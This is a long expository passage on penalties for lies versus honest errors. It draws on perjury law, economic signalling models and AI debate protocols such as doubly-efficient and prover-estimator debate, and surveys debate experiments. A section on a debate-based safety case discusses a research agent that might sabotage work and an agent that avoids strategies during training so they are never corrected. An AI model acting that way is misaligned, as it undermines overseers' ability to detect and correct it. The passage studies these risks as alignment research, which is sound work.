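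*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the same formula to test language models. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t, tells the model to answer only if it is more confident than that, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" scores zero. The penalty is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and 3 points at 75% (the paper prints 2 for the latter, but its formula gives 3).

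Most tests of language models have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know." A guess can then raise a score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

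They also want examiners to state the threshold in the instructions. If the penalty is secret, neither a cautious model nor a bold one can adapt to it, and which one scores better may depend on the penalty. Some school examiners already deduct marks for wrong answers and announce this in advance. A debate designer has the same reason to publish the penalty, since speakers who overestimate it will withhold statements the judge would have wanted.

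An examiner knows the right answers, but a judge in a debate usually does not. If an unexposed falsehood earns as much as a true statement, speaking pays whenever

c > 1 − 1/(q(1 + L)).

When opponents expose half of all falsehoods, a penalty of 1 no longer discourages even a wild guess, and keeping the threshold at 75% requires a penalty of 7 instead of 3.

The threshold also works only for speakers who know how reliable they are. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), language models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. With a penalty of 2, it will give those answers even though it loses an average of 0.2 points on each. This penalizes the model for overconfidence, which is a fault but not lying.

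In an experiment on conflicts of interest, *Deceptive Communication* found that people preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth. A penalty that applies only to false statements gives dishonest speakers another reason to evade.

### How perjury law separates lies from errors

The general American perjury statute, section 1621 of the federal criminal code, applies to a witness under oath who "willfully" states a material matter that he does not believe to be true. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A witness who believed what he said has not committed perjury, however much harm his mistake did.

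In the model, requiring proof of what the witness believed makes penalties rarer for everyone, especially honest speakers. Suppose the accuser can prove that the speaker knew the statement was false for 30% of exposed lies, and judges wrongly find such knowledge in 5% of exposed mistakes. Penalties between about 6.7 and 26.7 then work at an honest error rate of 30%, where no strict penalty did. The penalty has to be larger because most exposed liars escape it. A court can impose a large penalty, such as prison, but a debate judge can do little more than declare the speaker the loser.

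The word "material" narrows the offence to statements that bear on what the court has to decide. This protects honest speakers because their slips may concern anything, while liars have little reason to lie about details that do not matter. If only a third of honest errors are material, an overall error rate of 30% becomes an effective rate of 10%, and strict penalties between 2 and 4 become workable again.

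The leading case on evasive but literally true answers concerns Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was negotiating with its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, a lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was true, but he left out the personal account he had used in Geneva for nearly five years. A jury convicted him of perjury.

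In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger wrote that the statute does not cover a literally true answer, even if the witness meant to mislead. In his view, the lawyer should have noticed that Bronston had not answered the question and asked it again. Sincere witnesses also give unresponsive answers under pressure, and witnesses might be afraid to testify if jurors could convict them by guessing what such an answer implied. Burger cited a historical study which found that, when perjury first became a crime, the main concern was to avoid penalties severe enough to keep witnesses away.

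He also cited Montesquieu, who tried to explain why France punished perjury with death and England only with the pillory. In England the accused could call his own witnesses, which made false testimony less dangerous. For a designer, this suggests that good cross-examination can replace severe penalties.

Burger's reasoning depends on the questioner controlling what the witness talks about. In a footnote he distinguished fraud, where the law goes further in punishing true but misleading statements because the speaker chooses which facts to present. A debater who isn't answering a question makes the same choice. The case for tolerating misleading truths is therefore strongest in debates where the opponent can ask a follow-up question and require an answer.

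The Court took a similar view of a different statute in 2025. Howe's *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on "false statement" charges* describes the case of Patrick Thompson, who told people collecting a failed bank's debts that he had borrowed $110,000. That was the amount of his first loan, but two more had brought the total to $219,000. The justices unanimously held that a ban on false statements does not cover statements that are misleading but true. They left it to the lower courts to decide whether Thompson's statements, taken in context, were false.

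Section 1623 makes convictions easier in several ways. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires a "knowing" falsehood instead of the more demanding "willful" one. It also drops the old rule that one witness's word is not enough to prove perjury. In the Justice Department's sample indictment for irreconcilable statements, a man swears in one proceeding that he never received a loan from John Doe, but tells a grand jury in another that he did.

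The U.S. Code's *False declarations before grand jury or court* doesn't require the prosecutor to show which answer was false, but both answers must be material. The man also has a defence if he believed each answer when he gave it, perhaps because he found the cheque between the two. A debate rule that made a debater lose for any contradiction would be as easy to apply but wouldn't allow this defence.

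**Recantation.** A witness can also escape prosecution under section 1623 by admitting the falsehood during the same proceeding. The statute allows this if the falsehood has not yet substantially affected the proceeding, or if it has not become clear that someone will expose it. Courts disagree about whether both conditions must be met. In *United States v. Smith* (1994), the Eighth Circuit read the "or" literally, so either condition is enough. In *United States v. Fornaro* (1990), the Second Circuit joined several other courts in reading it as "and", because they did not want a witness to be able to lie, wait until someone found out, and then grudgingly take it back.

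The model supports the concern about last-minute recantations. If liars can use them to avoid the penalty in half of all exposures, the penalty needed to deter lying doubles from 2 to 4. If they can always avoid it, no penalty is large enough. Requiring early recantation solves this problem, because a liar who recants before anyone suspects him gives up the benefit of the lie.

An honest witness has less need of a recantation rule, since a mistake is not a crime, but she would need one badly under a strict debate rule. Ruth could correct herself without penalty if she remembered the right time before Karl objected, but after he produced the harbour notice, the stricter reading would leave her with the full penalty. Speakers also have to be told about a rule that is meant to encourage corrections. The Justice Department reminds prosecutors that they have no duty to tell a witness about recantation,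 even if they warn the witness about the penalties for perjury. Prosecutors can also charge under section 1621, which has no recantation defence. A trial court dismissed an indictment because prosecutors had done this, but Judge McKee reversed the dismissal in *United States of America, Appellant v. Robert J. Sherman* (1998).

Jurors can penalise a lying witness without convicting anyone, by refusing to believe the rest of the testimony. The old maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* ("false in one thing, false in everything") recommends this. American courts that still use it generally tell jurors that they may, but need not, disregard everything from a witness who deliberately lied about something material.

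John Henry Wigmore, the best-known American writer on the law of evidence, thought the maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" was worthless. Its mild form adds nothing to what jurors could already do, and its strong form is untrue because people who lie about one thing often tell the truth about others. Research on honest witnesses also suggests that a contradiction on one detail is weak evidence of how accurate the rest of their testimony is.

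The maxim, applied strictly, is also harshest on speakers who say the most. Suppose an honest speaker makes 20 statements, each with a 5% chance of error, and the opponent exposes half of the errors. She has about a 40% chance of having at least one error exposed and therefore losing all 20 statements. If she had made only one statement, her risk would have been 2.5%.

### What economists find about lying costs and lie detection

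The penalty model leaves out how listeners react when they expect lies. Economists study this with games in which a sender who knows the facts makes a claim and a receiver then decides what to do. In the basic version, called cheap talk, lying carries no penalty and nobody can detect it. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) explains that later models change one assumption at a time, either adding a penalty for lying or making lies detectable. Senders in the main models never make honest mistakes, so the results show what deters liars but not how large a penalty honest speakers can tolerate.

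*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008; journal version 2009) models a sender who wants the receiver to overestimate some quantity, such as the quality of a product. Lying carries a penalty, and each further exaggeration adds more to it than the last. The penalty may represent the risk of a fine after a random audit, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying.

Almost every sender exaggerates in the equilibria that Kartik studied. In an invented example, the seller of a car that deserves 6 out of 10 claims 7, and the buyer, who expects this, reads the 7 as a 6. If the seller had truthfully claimed 6, the buyer would have thought the car was worse than it is. The seller therefore exaggerates and incurs the penalty for lying, even though the buyer is not fooled. Sellers of the best cars have no room left to exaggerate, so they make the same claims and the buyer cannot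 tell their cars apart. Claims approach the truth as the penalty becomes very large, but some of this bunching always remains.

Raising the penalty for lies improves communication in Kartik's model, but moderate penalties still put truthful speakers at a disadvantage. Listeners assume that they are exaggerating like everyone else and discount what they say.

Other models give the receiver an imperfect lie detector instead. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, found that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's may reveal everything even when the chance of detecting a false claim is fairly small. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, summarise the conditions for full revelation as an intermediate chance of detection and a small enough conflict of interest. These conditions exclude the many contests in which the two sides want opposite verdicts.

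Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas (2018) studied a sender who always wants the receiver to think as highly of him as possible. As Sadakane and Tam describe the result, senders with poor products falsely claim to have excellent ones, while everyone else tells the truth. A sender with a middling product does not exaggerate because a receiver who detected the lie would take him for one of the worst. Honest senders with excellent products lose out because the receiver cannot tell them from undetected liars and so treats every very high claim as only moderately high.

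In Sadakane and Tam's own model, checking a claim is a burden on the receiver, and she decides when to check. Her best arrangement is to check precise high claims at random and let middling senders make vague but truthful claims that she never checks. The burden of checking cancels out the value of what she learns from it, so her whole benefit comes from deterring lies. This supports leaving speakers a safe way to be vague, at least when checks are burdensome.

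Better detection can also achieve nothing. Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, give the example of politicians who always want war and voters who want it only when it is good for them. The politicians fix in advance how often they will lie, and the voters know this policy. Suppose war would be good on 100 occasions out of 300, and voters support it if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The politicians' best policy is then as follows:

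| Chance of detecting a lie | Times they falsely call war good | Lies detected | Lies undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 133 | 33 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

With no detection, voters hear 100 true claims and 100 false ones, which is just enough to persuade them. When fact-checkers catch some of the lies, the remaining claims become more credible, so the politicians can lie more often until half the uncaught claims are false again. The voters gain nothing until the chance of detection exceeds 50%. Above that, better detection helps them, although the politicians then lie on some of the good occasions as well.

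Better detection can even make voters worse off. In a version where the politicians are bound by their policy only a third of the time, voters gain at first as detection improves. As it improves further, their payoff falls back to what it would be without detection, and it rises again only when detection becomes quite accurate.

When these politicians are caught lying, they lose only the voters' belief in that one claim. A penalty for each detected lie would give them a reason to lie less, so the result is an argument against relying on exposure alone. It also means that a designer cannot judge a lie detector by testing it on speakers who have not yet adapted to it.

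### The arguments for and against strict penalties

The best argument for strict penalties is that intent is hard to prove, and under a strict rule the judge has to decide only whether the statement was false. Only the speaker knows what he believed, so if the judge excuses honest mistakes, every exposed liar will claim to have made one. Intent is even harder to prove with AI debaters, because researchers do not agree on what it means for a model to believe something.

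A strict penalty also gives speakers a reason to check. Suppose honest speakers are wrong 30% of the time if they don't check and 5% of the time if they do, and that checking is as burdensome as a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 2 and half of errors exposed, checking lowers the expected penalty by 0.25, so it is worthwhile. No strict penalty worked in the model at an error rate of 30%, but penalties between 2 and 4 work if speakers can check this easily. A rule that punishes only deliberate lies does not encourage checking, and may give a speaker a reason not to find out whether a convenient statement is true.

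This argument fails where care makes little difference to accuracy. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear only once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. A penalty can teach the model to say that it does not know a date, but cannot supply the missing date. Human witnesses likewise cannot check what they saw a week ago if nobody recorded it. In such cases a strict penalty improves accuracy only by making models and witnesses decline to answer.

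The case against strict penalties is that they can fall mainly on honest speakers. Those who give the most detail take the most risk, while practised liars choose claims that nobody can test or mislead with true statements. Strict penalties also give an honest speaker who has made a mistake a reason to defend it. And the larger the penalty, the more an opponent gains by persuading the judge that a true statement is false. In the model, this incentive was enough to leave no workable penalty.

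Whether the penalty is deserved matters more for people than for AI systems in training, where a penalty is a signal that adjusts the program. But a penalty that stops lies may also stop honest objections, and that loss of information is just as serious for both. Abram Demski's scoring, which deducts a fixed 2 points for a refuted argument, has this problem too.

A designer can combine the two approaches by setting a small penalty for any exposed falsehood and a much larger one when there is separate evidence that the speaker knew it was false. Suppose honest speakers are wrong 30% of the time, the other figures are as before, and the largest penalty available is 6. A strict penalty cannot work at this error rate. A penalty of 6 that requires proof of knowledge also fails, because a liar loses only 0.9 on average and gains 1. But with a penalty of 1 for every exposed falsehood and 5 more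 on proof of knowledge, a liar loses 1.25 on average and an honest speaker about 0.19. Lying is then a net loss, while honest speech, worth 0.2, is still slightly worthwhile. A slightly higher rate of wrongful findings of knowledge would make honest speech a net loss too, so the larger penalty is safe only if the evidence of knowledge is good.

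## Leaving a margin for honest error in debate protocols

Penalties work badly when honest speakers are often wrong. A designer can protect honest speakers by deciding in advance how large a mistake must be to lose them the debate. The first theoretical results on AI debate assumed that debaters never make mistakes. Some later protocols let an honest debater be uncertain, or be wrong by up to a stated amount.

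### Ideal debaters and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues studied how much a weak judge can decide with help by replacing the human judge with a computer program that has to finish quickly. On its own, the program can answer only questions it can solve quickly. If one debater proposes a solution, the program can also answer questions whose solutions are quick to check. If the other debater may then reply, the first wins only with a statement that no reply can defeat, and the program can decide even harder questions. When the number of rounds may grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the program to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE.

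One such problem is counting the primes below some enormous number. As in the dispute over the sum of a list, Alice gives a count for each half of the range, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until the judge has a single number to test.

Under this procedure, Alice can lose for an honest mistake just as she can for a lie. If she gives the right total but puts one prime too many in the lower half, the counts for both halves are wrong, and Bob can follow either one down to a single number and win. If an honest Alice gets each split right 99% of the time, she gets all 30 splits right only 74% of the time. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming perfect play and unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

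### When a short debate misleads

Kovařík and Carey studied what happens when perfect debaters run out of time. In their model, a list of separate facts describes the world. Each debater gives an answer between 0 and 1, and then they take turns revealing N facts each. The judge knows in advance how likely each combination of facts is and updates correctly on every fact revealed. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. The model does not allow lying, because nobody gains from a lie that the opponent can point out and the judge can test and punish.

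If the honest debater has enough turns to reveal every fact the answer depends on, the honest debater wins. With one turn too few, the result can be as wrong as possible. For example, take a claim that is true exactly when four facts hold. All four do, but the judge thinks each is 10% likely, independently of the others. An honest debater with three turns raises the judge's estimate from 0.01% to 10%, and loses to an opponent who answers 0 and talks about irrelevant facts. A fourth turn would have raised the estimate to 100%.

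Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They describe two more kinds of trouble:

- Some debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of facts hold, each new fact can reverse the answer. A judge who thinks every fact unlikely will expect no more of them, and so will be confident after each turn and change sides at the next.
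- Some evidence is distracting. A dishonest debater reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fact that solves it.

They suggest that if reversing the order of the speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

Short debates are more accurate when no single fact matters much. In one model, each fact can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and debaters reveal facts one binary digit at a time. If the answer can vary by at most L, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^k, where k is √N rounded down. That is L/8 after nine rounds and L/32 after 25. Debaters in this model can leave things out but cannot be mistaken. Protecting a mistaken debater similarly depends on no small error changing the answer much.

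### Stating probabilities and checking one by sampling

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents protocols in which the honest side does little more work than the task requires, and the judge does far less. In the simplest protocol, the first debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the second points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The first debater can still lose because of a single honest mistake.

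However, many steps have no single right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks an AI system to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People will disagree about some of the flaws. The paper therefore treats human judgement as the answer of a person picked at random. The fact at issue is the share of people who would say yes, which the debaters have to predict.

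The protocol for such questions works as follows:

1. The first debater claims that the reasoning, carried out properly, ends in "yes" at least two times in three. The second debater disputes this.
2. At each step, the first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes.
3. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two, drops any whole number, and records "yes" for the step if the result is no greater than the stated probability. Neither debater can steer the outcome, because each number comes from a separate copy that has not seen the other.
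4. The second debater may stop the debate and dispute the latest probability.
5. The judge then puts that one question to a large sample of people. The first debater loses if the share who say yes differs from the stated probability by a set tolerance or more, and otherwise wins.
6. If nobody stops the debate, the answer recorded at the last step decides it.

In the caffeine review, the first debater might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the second debater disputes this and 75.1% of the sample find one, the first debater wins, even though the prediction was slightly off.

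The theorem needs a condition on the reasoning's sensitivity so that small errors don't add up to a wrong conclusion. The reasoning has sensitivity K if changing every step's probability by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × δ. Sensitivity is low when the conclusion rests on the average of many people's answers, but very high when it depends on whether an odd number of people said yes, because changing a single answer reverses the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that it hardly makes sense to ask people whether an odd number of them would say yes, since any survey contains small errors.

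The paper sets d to 150K, rounded up. The tolerance is 1/(4d), and the judge's sample has 192 × d² × ln 100 answers. For K = 1:

- d = 150
- tolerance = 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points
- sample = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers

These constants protect an honest debater. An honest first debater estimates the share by simulating many human answers, and its estimate is almost always within 1/(8d) of the true share. The judge's sample is also within 1/(8d) of it at least 98% of the time. When both are this close, the two errors together are smaller than 1/(4d), so the honest debater does not lose the dispute. (One line of the proof has 48 where the calculation gives 192, but the 98% is correct.) The paper also includes a computer-checked version of the proof with somewhat different constants, and recommends trusting those if in doubt.

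When the first debater is dishonest, an honest opponent has to decide which misses are worth disputing. With K = 1, the result depends on the size of the miss:

| Distance from the true share | What an honest opponent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 points | Almost never disputes it | The debate continues |
| 0.25 to 0.5 points | May or may not dispute it | The first debater almost always loses if there is a dispute |
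| 0.5 points or more | Almost always disputes it | The first debater almost always loses |

A dishonest debater can therefore get away with errors of up to half a point at every step, but the sensitivity condition keeps their combined effect on the conclusion below half a point.

The honest side is guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning a debate, mainly because the reasoning itself is partly random. The majority result of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

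Nobody will collect 20 million human answers to settle one dispute, but the theorem is interesting because this number depends on the sensitivity and not on the length of the argument. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard formula, gives the same 98% with only 3.3 million answers. With a tolerance of five points, it would require only about 3,700. But misses of up to 15 points could then go undisputed at every step, which at K = 1 could raise the chance of a wrong final "yes" from a third to nearly a half. Doubling K halves the tolerance, which quadruples the number of answers needed.

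The protocol has two other demanding requirements. The debaters must be able to predict human answers very accurately, and the first debater must write out an argument that a patient person could check in full.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted to keep the short debates of 2018, in which nobody writes out the whole argument. Such debates are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, where both sides may know that a flaw exists but neither can find it. Their protocol therefore doesn't require the honest opponent to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true.

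With Alice as prover and Bob as estimator, the debate runs like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely a "yes" is to be correct. Alice's first reward is larger the more probability Bob gives to her answer.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
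4. If these imply a different probability for the claim than the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she predicted the opposite.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

For example, Bob says a claim is 90% likely. Alice splits it into two subclaims that must both be true and says 90% is too high. If Bob then calls the subclaims independent and 60% likely each, he implies the claim is 36% likely, and Alice gains 0.54 (before the weighting for that round).

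Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says the claim is false, exactly one subclaim is false, and each subclaim is 90% likely to be true. His statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a subclaim and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 the one time in ten that it is false. She gains nothing on average, so Bob can defeat her argument by being honest about his uncertainty.

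This protects a debater like Ruth, who knew that one of Karl's two claims about the captain was false but not which. As an estimator, she could give each claim a 50% probability and add that they cannot both be true, instead of having to guess which one to attack.

The general proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. If there are few subclaims, the estimator needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the extra work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

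A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true claim. If Alice's claim requires 100 subclaims to be true, and all of them are, Bob can say the claim is false because exactly one subclaim is false, but he doesn't know which. He can then give each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice gains very little by exposing him.

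The protocol therefore protects an honest prover only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. For the chain of 100 necessary subclaims, ρ is 100. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is about 4. To deny that claim consistently, Bob must give a probability that is off by at least 25 percentage points for some study, and Alice can pick that study. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that Alice's gain when she finally exposes Bob outweighs her earlier losses.

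An honest prover who has only a fragile argument will lose, even if every step is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They suggest that debaters could give computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, since mathematical proofs often depend on every step, and use the protocol for the rest. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three co-authors who joined later found and fixed the error, and the definition above is the corrected one.

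The protocol guarantees correct results only on average, not on each question. Bob's probabilities are like those of a weather forecaster who says "30% chance of rain" on many days and is right overall. The forecast may look bad on a particular day, but nobody can make money by regularly betting against it. Similarly, Alice may gain from a wrong answer on a question where Bob's estimate is poor, but she does best across all the training questions by answering almost all of them correctly. This may be enough for training, but it gives little assurance to someone who needs the answer to one question.

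Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. The proof fixes her strategy and then constructs Bob's as a reply, so training has to let the estimator keep adapting to the prover.

A prover could also exploit prover-estimator debate by using the same term in different senses in different subclaims, as the dishonest side did in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination can catch this, but the protocol does not include it.

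### Debate based on fractional block sensitivity

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of stable arguments but gives a guarantee for each question. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob calculates how easily mistakes among them could overturn the claim. If the result is above a fixed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random and the debate moves to it. At the last level a human judge checks one statement, and Alice loses if she got it wrong.

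Bob calculates a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. He gives every subclaim a weight, so that any set of mistakes that would overturn the claim weighs at least 1 in total. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so each gets a weight of 1/17 and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim is false, checking one of the 66 at random finds a false subclaim at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. If Alice had said that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it. Each paper would then have a weight of 1, and the sensitivity would be 50. If the limit were 4, she would lose without further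 debate.

With three levels and a sensitivity of 4 at each, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer in each debate. Running 293 debates gives him a 99% chance of catching it at least once. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 statements.

Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and he uses the same method whatever Alice does. An honest Alice who gets everything right also wins whatever Bob does. This is stronger than an honest equilibrium, in which honesty is the best strategy only if the other side is honest too. It should also make training easier, since neither side has to adapt when the other changes strategy.

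The paper also proves that no other protocol can do much better on these arguments if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. If every split has sensitivity at least ρ, there are d levels, and the final statements are all different, a checker with error rate ε needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ human answers. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, that is 63 answers, compared with the 293 above. A designer could do better only by knowing something about how people form their judgements.

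The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she gets every subclaim right. If she has misread three of the 66 papers, her conclusion is still true, but Bob may pick one of the three. The table compares her with a lying Alice who has 17 false papers among the 66, when Bob makes 20 random picks at a single level:

| Alice loses if the picks find | Honest Alice loses | Lying Alice loses |
|---|---|---|
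| Any false subclaim | 61% | 99.7% |
| Two or more | 23% | 98% |
| Three or more | 6% | 92% |

The first row is the protocol as the paper states it, in which one exposed falsehood loses the debate. The other rows are variations that the paper does not analyse. They suggest that a designer could protect an honest but careless prover by counting mistakes, with a modest loss in deterrence, if her error rate is well below the rate needed to overturn the claim.

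### What error rate a deployment can tolerate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, asked how these results could support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

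Buhl and colleagues assume that debate training can limit mistakes to a small share of the agent's outputs but cannot rule them out. The company must then show that the remaining mistakes are too few to cause serious harm. Because nobody knows which mistakes will get past the judges, Buhl and colleagues treat each one, honest or not, as the most harmful action available to the agent.

The tolerable error rate therefore depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause harm. The paper gives no figure for this. If the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the expected number of bad actions is 10. If sabotage takes 50, it will probably fail. If one is enough, no realistic error rate is safe, and the argument doesn't apply. Resetting the data centre is meant to stop bad actions from adding up over several runs.

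However, an average error rate can hide a dangerous pattern. The company would also see a rate of 0.1% if one run in a thousand were bad from start to finish and the others were perfect. Buhl and colleagues plan to hold debates on the agent's actions and continue training it throughout its use, which should make long bad runs less likely. They also note that an agent might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and that nobody can reliably rule this out yet. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

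### Biased judges and confidently wrong debaters

All these theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth, or at least as correct on the simplest questions. Sampling more people removes random errors but not shared ones. If a common misconception leads 75% of people to see a flaw in a sound study, collecting 20 million answers will still give 75%. In that protocol, honesty means accurately reporting what people would say, even when they are wrong, so a debater who knows that the study is sound must still predict 75% or lose if the prediction is disputed.

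Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges are wrong about some questions. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts of a safety case. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers and letting debaters block questions on which people tend to be biased. But judges who do well in mathematics may do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check, and it is unclear how much bias would be acceptable.

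The theorems also assume that an honest debater has the knowledge it needs. A debater who sincerely predicts 95% when the true share is 75% misses by 20 points, which is 120 times the tolerance at K = 1, and loses just as a liar would. In prover-estimator debate, a prover who is sure that the estimator's figure is too low loses points if the figure is actually too high. The tolerance covers the small errors of a well-informed debater, but it protects a debater who is often confidently wrong no better than a strict penalty would.

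Two debaters may also confidently make the same mistake, especially if they are copies of one model. In doubly-efficient debate, the opponent then sees nothing to dispute, so the mistake goes unchallenged. Random picking is safer here because Bob can pick a subclaim without suspecting it. A shared mistake can still be caught if the human judge recognizes it.

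## Testing whether a set of rules favours the truth

The theorems don't show how real debaters and judges behave, so experimenters choose questions with known answers, have one side defend a wrong answer, and count how often the judge picks the right one. Most experiments compare debate with some other form of advice, and very few change one rule while keeping everything else the same.

### From physics puzzles to hidden stories

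In 2019 Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument could settle. A question about a slinky failed because none of the debaters could explain its behaviour, even though videos showed exactly what it did. Other questions turned out to be badly specified when someone tried to write the dishonest argument and found a reasonable case for it.

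The team first planned to show transcripts to paid online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation, right or wrong. They dropped this plan partly because the workers hurried, and partly because the debates did not work reliably even for careful judges. They used their target of more than 90% correct judgements in ten minutes instead, reasoning that a systematic advantage for honesty should be obvious without a statistical comparison.

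A high target also takes few debates to test. If judges were right only 90% of the time, they would have less than a 5% chance of judging 29 independent debates in a row correctly, so a run of 29 is good evidence that their accuracy is above 90%. If they make one mistake, reaching the same confidence takes 46 debates.

The researchers became convinced that free debate would not reach the target. The dishonest side could dodge questions, as in the iceberg debates, and both sides tended to repeat the most persuasive part of their case instead of narrowing the dispute. The honest side also seemed to do worse when it spent the debate attacking how the other side framed the problem. The researchers found many ways a debate can fail, but their later rules, which included narrowing rounds and cross-examination, changed several things at once, so the work did not show how much any one rule improved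 the judges' accuracy.

Other researchers turned to reading tests. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk by Julian Michael, describes the usual design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not. Each debater defends a different answer to a question about the story and may show the judge quotations certified to be in the text. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

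In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not help judges. In 2023 Michael and his colleagues hired about half of New York University's debating team and found that judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with AI debaters. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. With consultancy, they became less accurate as the adviser got more persuasive, but the AI judge in that comparison believed the adviser about 90% of the time. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge and trained a model to debate. Debate was still the only method in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the model got better at arguing.

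Certifying quotations is a limited rule against lying, since a debater can quote selectively but cannot invent a passage. These experiments compared debate with consultancy, so they do not show how much the quotation rule contributed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence for the judge. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic questions with nothing hidden from the judge, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

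### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate helps even though the judge can see everything. One AI system, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic of equal ability says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles based on coloured grids.

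The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so a judge who approved everything would do badly. Each score, called F1, combines the share of those solutions the judge identified with how often the judge's identifications were right.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
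| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
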